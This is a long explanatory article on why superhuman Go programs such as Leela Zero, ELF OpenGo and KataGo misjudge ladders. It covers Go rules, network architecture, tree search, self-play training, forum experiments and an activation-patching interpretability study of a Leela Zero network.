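# Ladders and Cyclic Groups: Two Blind Spots of Superhuman Go Networks

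## Go, its capture rules and the programs that play it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Go was hard for computers for decades because a position offers up to 362 moves (361 intersections and the option to pass) and a game lasts for hundreds of moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built around neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successors play much better than human professionals, but they have misjudged two kinds of position that ordinary club players handle: ladders, which are long chases in which every attacking move forces the reply, and cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that close into a ring. Both failures are relevant to how a neural network evaluates a position in a single pass, without trying out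 any moves.

### Liberties, capture and eyes

Players place stones on the intersections of the lines (the "points") and do not move them afterwards. Two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules most programs use, each side then scores its stones plus the empty points it has surrounded, and White adds a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second. No move may recreate an earlier whole-board position.

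A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so two black stones side by side in open space have six between them. This is not the algebraic meaning of "group". The American Go Association's *Rules of Go* calls such stones a "block", and the British Go Association's *Go Rules Quick Reference* calls them a "chain". Players often use "group" more loosely for stones that work together without being connected. The strict sense, which *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also adopts, covers only connected stones, which survive or are captured together.

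When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, all the stones in the group are removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. For example, a white stone in the centre with black stones above it, below it and to its left is in atari, and Black can capture it by playing to its right. If White plays there first, the resulting two-stone group has three liberties.

Computers need an exact definition of capture. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* bases its definition on whether a point "reaches" a colour, meaning that a path of adjacent points, all of the starting point's own colour, leads to a point of that other colour. After each move, the player removes any enemy stones that do not reach an empty point. The path can be any length, so a stone in one corner may survive only because of a single empty point on the far side of the board. NRICH's *Behind the Rules of Go* gives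 a matching procedure for finding a group, which starts from one stone and repeatedly adds neighbouring stones of the same colour until there are none left to add.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Three black stones can make one eye around an empty corner point, with a stone on each edge beside it and a third on the diagonal to connect them. White can capture all three stones by filling the four liberties outside and then playing in the corner, their last liberty.

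A slightly bigger shape is safe for good. Put four black stones in a row on the second line, starting at the side of the board, and two more on the first line, underneath the second and the fourth. The group now encloses two separate points, the corner and the third point along the edge. White may fill all six liberties outside and still has no way in. A white stone on either enclosed point would have no liberty of its own, while the other eye would still give the black group one, and the rules forbid such suicide. (Tromp and Taylor have no separate ban on suicide, but under their rules the lone stone would vanish at once and leave the board as it was before the move, which the ban on repeated positions rules out.)

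A group that has two eyes, or can make them whatever the opponent does, is alive. A group that its owner cannot save is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The three stones in the corner are dead once living white stones enclose them, and players usually agree to remove such stones at the end of the game without playing out the capture. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the one with more liberties generally survives. "Alive" and "dead" describe the outcome of future play, though an experienced player can often tell which applies from the present shape.

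### From board to verdict in one pass

Nearly all strong Go programs have followed the design of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network f that takes a position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each possible next move. The value v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

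The network receives the position as 17 grids of zeros and ones, each 19 by 19. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, one for the current position and seven for earlier ones, and eight do the same for the opponent. The history is included because the rules forbid repeating a position. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. No grid counts liberties or shows which stones belong together, so the network has to compute any such information it needs.

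The network computes by 3×3 convolution, which produces, for every point, a weighted sum of the numbers on that point and its eight neighbours across all the input grids, with the same weights everywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero uses 256 sets of weights to produce 256 new grids. A rescaling step follows, and then a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such convolutions make up a residual block, which adds their result to its own input so that later blocks refine earlier results. AlphaGo Zero has one initial convolution followed by 19 residual blocks, or 39 in its larger version. Two small output sections, the policy head and the value head, turn the final grids into p and v.

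After one 3×3 convolution in this stack, the numbers at a point depend only on points at most one step away, counting a diagonal step as one. Each further convolution combines the results at neighbouring points, which extends the reach by one step. After k convolutions the reach is k steps, which covers a square of (2k+1) by (2k+1) points called the receptive field. The rescaling, the rectifier and the addition work on each point separately, so information moves at most one point per convolution and two per residual block.

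With the opening convolution included, b blocks give a reach of 1 + 2b points. A signal therefore needs four blocks to travel the nine points from the centre to the edge, and nine blocks to travel the 18 points from one corner to the opposite one. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has 39 convolutions before its output heads, enough for a signal to cross the board twice, so reach alone does not limit such a network. The tighter limit is the number of computation steps that can depend on one another, which is the same for a quiet position as for a complicated fight.

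AlphaGo Zero's output heads are an exception to the one-point rule, because they contain layers that combine all points at once. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced KataGo, which has two further exceptions. Its first convolution is 5×5 and so reaches two points, and two or three of its blocks use "global pooling", which takes the average and maximum of a grid over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. Global pooling can tell a distant corner that some group is in atari, for example, but the summary is identical at every point and does not by itself include the group's location.

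### Search

During a game, the programs choose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and uses the network to decide which ones to explore. Each round starts from the current position and follows one move after another down the search tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the averages of all the positions along the way. Researchers call such a round a playout, a rollout, a simulation or a visit. After its allotted number of visits, the program plays the move that the search tried most often. With only one visit, there is no search, and the network's policy determines the move.

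At each step of the walk KataGo takes the move c with the highest score, which Wu defines as

V(c) + c_PUCT · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average evaluation of all the positions that the search has reached through c, so this term favours moves that have turned out well. P(c) is the probability that the policy gave to c before any search. N(c) is the number of visits c has had, and ΣN is the total over all the moves available at that point. The constant c_PUCT, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets how much weight exploration gets against results. The second term works as a bonus. It grows slowly as visits go to the alternatives and shrinks as c receives visits of its own, so in the long run the measured average V(c) decides. (A move with no visits has no average yet, and KataGo fills in a provisional figure based on the value of the position before it.)

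The search depends heavily on the network. After 100 visits, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 1.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, which is large enough that the search will soon try it. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.011, which rises to only 0.11 after 10,000 visits. If the one move that rescues a group has a tiny policy probability, the search may use all its visits on other moves. If the network also misjudges the positions at the ends of the lines, more visits mostly add more wrong values to the average until some line runs far enough to reach the capture.

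### Learning from self-play

The network begins with random weights and plays against itself, choosing each move by search. For every position the program stores the search result π, meaning the share of visits that each move received, and once the game is over it adds the result z, which is +1 or −1 for the player who was to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

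The first term is the squared difference between the value output and the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy p equals the search result π. The third is a small penalty on large weights θ, which reduces overfitting to chance patterns in the data. Better outputs make the search stronger, the stronger search produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 visits per move.

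The policy therefore learns to give, in one pass, an answer that previously required search, but only for positions that turn up in self-play. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, the data contain almost nothing to correct a wrong judgment of it, and the program can keep improving against itself without losing a game because of the error. Self-play adds some random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that the program tries unusual moves, but a few such moves are unlikely to produce a rare arrangement of forty stones.

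KataGo's network is also trained to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu's reason is that ownership targets show where on the board the network was wrong, which a win or loss alone does not.

### Four programs, and what "superhuman" rests on

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, and much of the later research uses open reconstructions. For Facebook's ELF OpenGo, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-block network on about 20 million self-play games with 2,000 graphics processors, and published the code and weights. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, spread the same work over many private computers. Its inputs are almost exactly those of AlphaGo Zero, with 16 grids of stones, two for the side to move, and nothing specific to Go tactics. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 processors. It does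 receive some computed Go knowledge, including grids that mark stones with few liberties and stones that a ladder can capture. KataGo is still used in research, and the 2026 study of complexity in Go takes its evaluations from it.

Some of the evidence that such programs outplay people comes from games against professionals, and some comes from games against other programs that had beaten professionals. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online and, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) note in *AlphaGo Zero*, had also beaten Ke Jie, then the world's number one. The clearest direct evidence comes from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The professionals had unlimited time, while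 the program took up to 50 seconds a move, or about 80,000 visits.

The case that KataGo is superhuman rests on an estimate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimated its strength relative to ELF OpenGo, which had a 20–0 record, through a series of matches between programs. The estimate uses the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

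| KataGo's setting | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2,740 | weak professional |
| 8 visits per move | about 3,060 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 visits per move | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the top-rated player |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 visits. The estimate has weaknesses, some of which they point out. It assumes that ELF OpenGo would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, but 20 straight wins only establish a win rate of at least about 83 percent at the usual confidence level. It also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats the champion, A would beat the champion too. The same work contains a clear exception, a program that beats KataGo by exploiting rings of stones but loses to amateurs.

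AlphaGo Zero shows a similar gap. Its network alone was rated 3,055, a little below the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, while the network with search was rated 5,185. "Superhuman" therefore describes the network and search together, in ordinary games. The network alone plays closer to the level of a modest professional, which is still remarkable without trying out any moves.

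### Reading ahead and judging by pattern

A player can judge a position by reading or by pattern. Reading means examining future moves one by one (Black plays here, White has to answer there) until the outcome is clear. Judging by pattern means going straight from the current position to a verdict. A player who recognises the six-stone corner shape knows that it lives, but anyone new to it has to check White's moves in turn. Reading takes longer for longer lines, and it is certain if it covers every reply that matters. Judging by pattern takes the same effort every time, but its reliability depends on how closely the position resembles the ones behind the pattern.

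In a Go program, the search looks ahead through possible moves and the network evaluates positions. But the network could also do some looking ahead itself, since it applies 39 convolutions in a row and nothing in the design prevents some of them from working out what happens next. There are at least three accounts of what might happen inside the network.

The network might evaluate a position by adding up the contributions of thousands of local rules of thumb, such as that a stone with one liberty is in trouble or that a solid wall facing open space is worth points. Such a network should make mistakes when the decisive fact is far away or when the familiar signs are all misleading. Its mistakes should also appear and disappear with small changes in the surroundings that don't affect the outcome.

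The network might instead compute future moves internally in a single pass, and there is evidence for this in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess relative of Leela Zero. They found that altering the network's internal numbers on the squares of future moves disturbed its output unusually strongly. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from those numbers, identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. They had selected positions with a single best line, where look-ahead was most likely to show. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect up to seven moves ahead and found that it varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues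 that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result.

None of this necessarily transfers to Go, because the chess network is a transformer, in which any square can exchange information with any other within one layer. A convolutional Go network passes information point by point, so a line of play that runs across the board would use many of its layers.

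The remaining account is a general procedure that is right on common positions and wrong on rare ones. For example, a stack of convolutions could carry out the NRICH recipe for finding a group, which works outwards from stone to stone, by moving one step along the group per layer. This would handle nearly every group in nearly every game. But if a winding group stretched more than 39 steps along its stones, the network would run out of layers before information about a liberty at one end reached the other. Unlike the errors of a bag of local rules, this error would appear whenever the rare feature was present, whatever the rest of the board looked like, and a researcher could in principle trace it to the step that fails. A real network may well mix all three, for example by using a general procedure to count liberties and rules of thumb for everything the count leaves open.

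## Ladders and why networks misjudge them

Ladders are among the first tactics that Go players learn. A ladder can last more than fifty moves, but amateurs read it to the end because each side has only one move worth considering at each step. Several programs that could beat professionals misjudged ladders, sometimes even with thousands of search visits per move.

### One ladder, move by move

In a ladder, every move by the attacker gives atari, and the chased group can only extend onto its last liberty. If extending leaves the group with one liberty, the attacker captures it. If it has three or more, no single move can give atari and the group has escaped. If it has two, the attacker fills one, the group extends onto the other, and the process repeats. The ladder works if the attacker can continue until the group has only one liberty after extending.

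The online lesson *Capturing Stones* starts a ladder with White stones on D4 and E4 and Black stones on C4, D3, E3 and D5. (Letters mark the columns from the left, skipping I, and numbers mark the rows from the bottom.) The white pair has two liberties, E5 and F4. If Black gives atari at E5, White extends to F4 and escapes with three liberties. Pandanet's *Ladders* also warns beginners against giving atari from the wrong side. Black should play F4 instead, and the chase then goes as follows.

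| Black gives atari at | White extends to | White's liberties |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | E5 | F5, E6 |
| E6 | F5 | G5, F6 |
| G5 | F6 | G6, F7 |
| F7 | G6 | H6, G7 |

At each turn Black has two ways to give atari, but only one stops White from reaching three liberties. Every four moves, the same shape reappears one point higher and one point further right. If the rest of the board is empty, the chase ends in the top right corner, where Black's 29th move (the 57th move overall) captures thirty white stones.

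If White also has a stone at Q15, eleven diagonal points from E4, the first 42 moves are the same. But White's extension to P15 now connects to that stone, giving the group three liberties, at P16, Q16 and R15. Black cannot give atari, and the chasing stones are now a liability because each stands alone with few liberties. A white move at G4, for example, puts the stones on F4 and G5 in atari at the same time, and Black can save only one. Matthews, in *Ladders and Nets*, calls such double threats a quick way to lose the game.

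In MikeKyle's thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, John Fairbairn wrote that instead of reading ladders, people mostly use a "rule of six" and look for stones in a diagonal band six points wide. The ladder itself will fill four points of each row, but a ladder breaker just outside them can still help the fleeing stones by taking a liberty from one of the attacker's stones. Another player replied that he had never used the rule, and Fairbairn granted that it gets messy when several stones lie in the band. Still, people have a shortcut that settles most ladders without working through the moves, and a network could in principle learn something like it.

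### Nets and chases with a choice

A net catches stones without chasing them. If White has a stone on E5 and Black has stones on D5, D6, E4 and F4, Black can net the white stone by playing F6, which leaves it with both its liberties. If White pushes out at F5, Black blocks at G5. If White then tries E6, Black fills the last liberty at E7. The fight stays within a few points of E5, so the far side of the board doesn't affect it. For that reason, players who see that Black could also chase the stone in a ladder often prefer the net.

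Some chases do give the fleeing side a choice. John Tromp, co-author of the rules quoted earlier, explained how in a mailing-list discussion started by Castelán Castro (2018), *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*. A group in atari has a single liberty, so the only alternative to extending is to capture something. Marcel Crâşmaru and Tromp used such captures to build ladders that are PSPACE-hard on boards of unlimited size, which means that solving them is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Tromp suspected that ladders in which the attacker loses no stones are easy to decide, though he expected this to be difficult to prove. Most of the ladders that Go programs misjudged were plain ones, decided by a single line of play.

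### Range is not the obstacle

A ladder advances one diagonal point every four moves, so it takes about 4d moves to cross d diagonal points. Each residual block carries information two points, so information crosses the same distance in about d/2 blocks. For d = 12, the ladder takes 48 moves but information crosses it in 6 blocks, and even the longest diagonal takes only 9 blocks. A network of 20 or 40 blocks can therefore combine information about the start of any ladder and the stone that breaks it, so the distance information can travel does not by itself explain the network's errors.

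The number of steps could still matter. If a network had to play the ladder out internally, one move per convolution, 48 moves would take 48 convolutions, which is more than the 41 in a 20-block network but fewer than the 81 in a 40-block network. But the rule of six may allow a much shorter method. Each point could carry a signal that means "the nearest stone along this diagonal is white", and each convolution could pass it on by one point. Twelve convolutions would then carry the signal from a breaker twelve points away, and a few more could compare it with the signals on neighbouring diagonals.

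The network has to learn this relay in training, however. Forum member moha, writing in MikeKyle's thread, thought this was close to the limit of what ordinary training can find, because several layers must pass along a quantity that is useless until the last one combines it with the rest. He also said that a few people had succeeded by computing the diagonal scans by hand and feeding them to a network. His report is secondhand, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

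### How far the search gets

When the network misjudges a ladder, the search may not correct it, even though the right line has almost no branches. The search divides its visits according to the policy, so even if only a small share goes to wrong moves at each step, the losses compound over forty moves. As a rough model, if the policy gives the correct move probability p at every step and the visits divide in the same proportions, the share of visits that reaches move 40 is p^40.

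| Probability p of each correct move | Visits reaching move 40, out of 1,600 | Out of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 206 | 822 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

If the policy picks the right move with probability p = 0.9 each time, 24 of 1,600 visits reach move 40. At p = 0.7, practically none do. Even four times as many visits deepen the search by only about 13 moves at p = 0.9 and 4 moves, or one diagonal step of the ladder, at p = 0.7.

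The model leaves out the value output, which also guides the search. Visits drift back to the ladder when the alternatives turn out badly, as they usually do in a working ladder, so the model is too pessimistic if the network recognises that those alternatives are bad. If the network wrongly judges the ladder itself to be bad, visits drift away from it. The model also ignores that each visit adds only one new position to the tree, so reaching move 40 takes at least forty visits along the line. The probabilities change along the way. In *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), a forum study of Leela Zero, xela found networks that gave the first escaping move a tiny probability but, once that move was on the board, put most of the probability on continuing. The search doesn't need to reach the end of the ladder if the value output already reflects the result halfway through.

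A ladder that starts several moves into a variation is even harder to read. If five moves come before it and each has a probability of 0.3, only about 4 of 1,600 visits reach the ladder's first move, which is too few to read forty moves. A program may therefore handle a ladder correctly when it starts on the next move, but play into the same ladder when it is five moves away.

xela (2020), in *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, describes such trouble in a real game. Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, was playing against Leela Zero's network number 195, which had time for about 3,000 visits per move. It started a ladder that did not work. By Uberdude's check it would have needed about 11,000 visits to see that. The position also contained a subtler resource, a cut at G2, far from the chased stone, that makes the ladder work. Uberdude thought most amateurs of middling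 dan rank would find it, because a person who sees the ladder fail can ask which move would repair it. Starting from a position two steps into the ladder, a 20-block KataGo network gave the cut a probability below 0.1 percent and first examined it after about 15,000 visits. Leela Zero's 40-block network 258 needed about 10,000.

Making the search narrower or wider does not solve both problems. In *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, Uberdude observed that reading a ladder requires a narrow search that runs quickly down one line, while finding an overlooked move like that cut requires a wide one. moha objected that a narrow search reads a ladder to the end only if the policy favours the ladder moves for both sides, even in a ladder that fails. Training works against this because it moves the policy towards the search's choices, and a search that reads correctly drops the failing moves.

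### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind noticed the difficulty in 2017. After 19 hours of its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero's games showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory, but it learned ladders much later. Silver and colleagues found this surprising because people learn ladders early, but they mention it in only one sentence and did not measure it. AlphaGo Zero also had to learn ladders from the positions of the stones alone, since DeepMind had dropped the computed ladder inputs used in the original AlphaGo.

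Tian and colleagues measured how well ELF OpenGo handled ladders as it trained. They had let an early version of the program play on the Computer Go Server, where Go programs play each other online, and collected 100 of its games that contained ladders. They took the position from each game in which the ladder was decisive, then rotated and reflected these 100 positions to make 800. At successive stages of a new training run, they counted how often the network chose a move that would get it into trouble with the ladder.

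The error rate fluctuated widely and never settled at zero. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, stayed constant. Tian and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after 500,000 batches of 2,048 positions and again after 1,000,000. Each time, the program got worse at ladders before it recovered. Searching with 6,400 rollouts instead of 1,600 generally reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, which is broadly consistent with the p^40 model.

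Their explanation is that convolutional networks memorise particular situations because they lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning a built-in tendency to learn one kind of rule more easily than another. The setbacks after each cut fit this guess, because a general procedure, once learned, should survive smaller adjustments, while a set of memorised cases might not. But they didn't test the idea, for instance by checking whether errors were rarer on ladders that resembled common ones. The test set is also biased. It comes from games in which a ladder proved decisive for this program, so the program's error rate is probably higher on it than in ordinary play. And because the 800 positions were made from 100, they are not 800 independent trials.

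ELF OpenGo rarely lost a game because of this weakness. In its 20 wins against professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind these drops. A forum check in *Elf OpenGo paper released* suggests some improvement between versions. In one of the professional games, the first public network favored running out of a working ladder, which only loses more stones, while the second mostly did not after a few thousand visits.

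### Leela Zero's networks compared

Leela Zero's volunteers trained networks of growing size and kept the old ones, so they could be compared on the same ladders. In March 2020 xela, a 3-dan amateur, tested seven networks, from 5 to 40 blocks, on two positions, with 2,000 playouts per position. In one position, White could capture a black stone by starting a ladder at G4. In the other, black stones in the far corner broke the ladder, so G4 was a mistake. The percentages below are the probabilities that each network's policy gave to G4 before any search.

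| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder broken | Choice in the broken case after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | another move |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | another move |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | another move |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | the broken ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | the broken ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | the broken ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | another move |

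For networks of up to 20 blocks, the two columns of percentages are nearly the same. These networks recognised the start of a ladder, but whether the ladder worked made little difference to their output. The nearest breaking stone was twelve points from G4, a distance that takes six blocks to cover, so the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had more than enough range to reach it.

More surprisingly, the middle-sized networks did worse on the broken ladder than the smallest ones. The 5- and 6-block networks did not strongly favor any move, so the search used a few hundred playouts on the ladder, read far enough to find that it fails and switched to another move. The same lack of a strong preference hurt Network 45 in the other position, where it kept trying ataris from the wrong side and missed the working ladder even after a million playouts. The 10-block network used 1,852 of its 2,000 playouts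 on G4 without finding the refutation. It gave Black's escape a probability of only 6 percent, so the escape received 34 playouts. These followed the ladder part of the way, to a position that the value output still scored at 79 percent for White, so the search did not give the escape more playouts.

The 40-block network got both positions right with almost no reading. xela wondered whether a bigger network had solved the problem, but said it would take many more positions to be sure. Network 258 also had far more training than the smaller ones, so size may not fully explain the result. Uberdude pointed out that the network might have learned only that a black stone in that corner is bad for ladders heading there. He proposed moving the stone one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, to see whether the policy changed at the right moment.

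Another member of the forum, ez4u, soon found a failure in the newer network 266. White had started the working ladder, and Black replied with a ladder breaker near the opposite corner. Leela Zero preferred to answer that stone locally, which left the ladder broken. In 1.3 million playouts on this answer, it tried Black's escape three times. When ez4u played the escape, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 playouts. The network and the search could judge the ladder, but the escape's policy probability was so low that the search almost never tried it. A 15-block KataGo network, which receives computed ladder information as an input, dealt with the same position in 252 playouts.

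### Does self-play hide ladders?

In January 2018, after a human exploited Leela Zero's trouble with ladders on an online server, Bill Spight suggested in Uberdude's thread *Leela Zero Stuck* that the trouble came from self-play, because both sides have the same blind spot. If neither side can tell whether a ladder works, they never play it out, and the network never learns the answer.

The squared error (z − v)² that trains the value output shows how this could happen. Suppose a ladder decides the game, the players play it out, and the network cannot predict whether it works. Its best guess is v = 0, which gives an error of 1 every time, while a network that judged the ladder correctly would have an error of 0. Ladders that are played out therefore give a strong training signal. But if the chased side always assumes that the ladder works and abandons the stone, the attacker captures it whether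 or not the ladder would have worked. The result of the game is then the same in both cases, so the network is not penalized for failing to tell them apart.

moha objected that players do have a reason to test unclear ladders. A side that is losing has little to lose by gambling, so ladders should turn up in self-play after all, and a side that is ahead should learn to avoid them. He was surprised that Leela Zero did not. Another member, kwhyte, replied that the network would probably first learn to trust every long ladder, because running out of a ladder that works costs more than chasing in one that fails. The occasional random experiment would not cure this. A player who chases a third of the way across the board and then stops ends up in a terrible position, and the lesson might be "never stop a ladder" as easily as "never start an unclear one".

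Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo ended up with opposite habits. Uberdude recalled that Leela Zero, around network 157, tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. The near-identical percentages in xela's table show the same habit in Leela Zero. moha remembered a period when Leela Zero's preference swung back and forth, which he thought probably depended on whether each network had seen more ladders won or lost in training. He also thought that a separate bias, from the way the project tested networks, had made early Leela Zero gamble on ladders more. The project stopped a test match between networks early if the first results clearly favoured one side, so a quick win, typically from an early ladder, counted for more than a slow one. Two programs with nearly the same design and training method should not differ so much if each was computing the outcome of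 the ladder. Each seems instead to have picked up a default from its own games.

Networks must have learned something about ladders from self-play, though. ELF OpenGo's handling of them improved over long stretches of training, and Leela Zero's 40-block network learned to separate xela's two positions, and both trained only on self-play games. The policy also learns from the search, so whenever the search reads a ladder correctly, the policy is trained on the right answer even if neither player plays the ladder out. But the search reads long ladders correctly only when the policy is already good at them. Scarce examples and a hard computation would both slow this cycle. Counting the ladders played out in the 20 million self-play games that Facebook published with ELF OpenGo could show how scarce the examples were.

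## Whether Leela Zero reads a ladder or recognises it

In xela's forum test, Leela Zero's 40-block network distinguished a working ladder from a broken one before any search, but two positions are not enough to show how it did so. In 2023 Haoxing Du, an intern at the AI safety group Redwood Research, studied the internals of a 40-block Leela Zero network to find out. Du chose it over the stronger KataGo because KataGo's network receives computed ladder information as input, which leaves it little to compute about ladders.

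### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated positions in which Black is chasing a white group and has the next move. Each position came in two versions, with and without a ladder breaker. The pairs varied in where the ladder started, where the breaker stood and how long the chase had run. For each board, Du recorded the probability the policy assigned to continuing the ladder.

Over 50 pairs, that probability averaged 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one, a nearly twelvefold drop. Du averaged the natural logarithms of the probabilities (−0.925 and −3.375), so one board with a tiny probability lowers these figures more than it would an ordinary average. The 39.7 percent is far below the 97 percent in xela's position, perhaps because the generated boards offered Black other good moves, but the drop matters more than the starting level.

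### Copying numbers between boards

Du used activation patching to find where the difference arises. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. In Leela Zero, each residual block passes on 256 board-sized grids of activations, called channels.

The researcher first runs the network on the board with the breaker and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on the board without the breaker, but overwrites the activations at some chosen place, such as one channel in one block, with the stored ones and lets the calculation continue. If the probability of the ladder move falls compared with an ordinary run on the board without the breaker, the copied activations contained information about the breaker that later blocks use.

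Du expressed the result as a percentage of the full difference between the two boards. With L for the logarithm of the ladder move's probability,

effect = (L_patched − L_clear) / (L_breaker − L_clear)

With Du's averages, the bottom of the fraction is −3.375 + 0.925 = −2.45. Suppose a patch lowers the logarithm from −0.925 to −2.15. The top is then −1.225 and the effect is 50 percent. The ladder move then has a probability of 11.6 percent, which is below the midpoint of 39.7 and 3.4 percent (about 22 percent) because the scale is logarithmic. An effect of 100 percent would mean that the copied numbers alone make the network respond to the clear board as if the breaker were there.

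The measure tests whether some activations are enough to make the network respond as if there were a breaker, but not whether the network would still detect a real breaker without them.

### A signal in the first five blocks

Du first patched each of the 256 channels in turn, at every block. The effect was below 0.1 percent for 13 channels and between 0.1 and 1 percent for another 91, so a large part of the network has almost nothing to do with ladder breakers. The remaining channels, about 150, had larger effects and were too many to analyse one by one.

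Path patching, a refinement that changes only what travels along one route through the network, showed that blocks before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the output. But the first five or so had a very large indirect effect through later blocks, so they may compute a result that the rest of the network uses.

Most of that result came from a single channel, number 118. Copying it in layers 0 to 4 (the first five blocks, since Du counts from zero) had an effect of 79.9 percent. On the average pair, this lowers the ladder move from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The next most important channel, number 244, had an effect of 15.7 percent, which leaves the move at about 27 percent. The patch to channel 118 replaces 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks pass along.

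The signal also appears about as early as it can. In one of Du's examples, the breaker is so far from the ladder move that its influence needs at least four blocks to reach it, and by layer 4 channel 118 looked completely different on the two boards. The choice of move takes much longer to form. When Du fed the activations of intermediate blocks directly into the policy head, the favoured moves began to stand out by about layer 10 on two example boards. On 50 boards from real games, the full set of probabilities came close to the final ones only after layer 30.

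The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks that failed xela's test each had at least twice as many blocks as the 40-block network needs to form its signal. Lack of depth therefore seems unlikely to explain their failure, unless using the signal requires more blocks than they had. Learning such a signal may instead take more training than those networks received.

It is still unclear how the first blocks compute channel 118, which encodes the network's assessment of the ladder's path. Du traced the channel's inputs backwards and found 154 combinations of layer and channel that mattered: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they reproduced only 31.5 percent of the difference between the boards, or about 40 percent of what channel 118 itself carries.

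### Where the finding stops

Du used only two starting lengths for the chase in the 50 pairs because the network's judgement was much worse when the chase had already gone on for longer or shorter than that. Du's explanation is that players almost never play ladders out, so long ones are rare in the training games. That makes sense for the long ladders but doesn't account for the short ones. The 79.9 percent therefore describes the network only on ladder lengths where it was already known to do well.

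Channel 118 also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, from the upper right to the lower left. The network uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so what it learns about a ladder in one place carries over to others, but nothing in its design carries this over to a rotated board. Naomi Bashkansky and a colleague studied the other three directions and found what appeared to be a similar early signal for each, in separate channels, so the network seems to have learned the same technique separately for each direction.

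As a control, Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy's output changed completely, as it should, but channel 118 looked almost the same as before. The channel therefore responds to the stone that would break a ladder even when there is no ladder. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder itself, and Du did not identify that part.

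### Three accounts against the evidence

In a single pass, a Go network might add up local rules of thumb, play out future moves internally, or apply a general procedure that fails in rare cases. Du's results are evidence against parts of all three explanations, but most strongly against the network playing the ladder out.

A network that reads a ladder move by move would need activations that represent stones not yet on the board, at the points where the chase will put them. Those activations should vanish when there is no chase, and disturbing them halfway along the path should change the network's prediction of whether the ladder works. The network should also handle ladders of any starting length, since each step of the chase repeats the one before.

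Channel 118 fails the test of dependence on a chase, because it hardly changes when the ladder is removed. The network as a whole fails the test of starting length. Move-by-move reading would also be hard to fit into the early layers. If the breaker is eight diagonal points away, the chase takes about 32 moves to reach it, but the opening convolution and first five blocks contain only 11 convolutions, so each would have to advance the ladder by about three moves. A convolution could perhaps advance it by a whole four-move cycle, but the network would then be relying on the ladder's repeating shape rather than examining moves.

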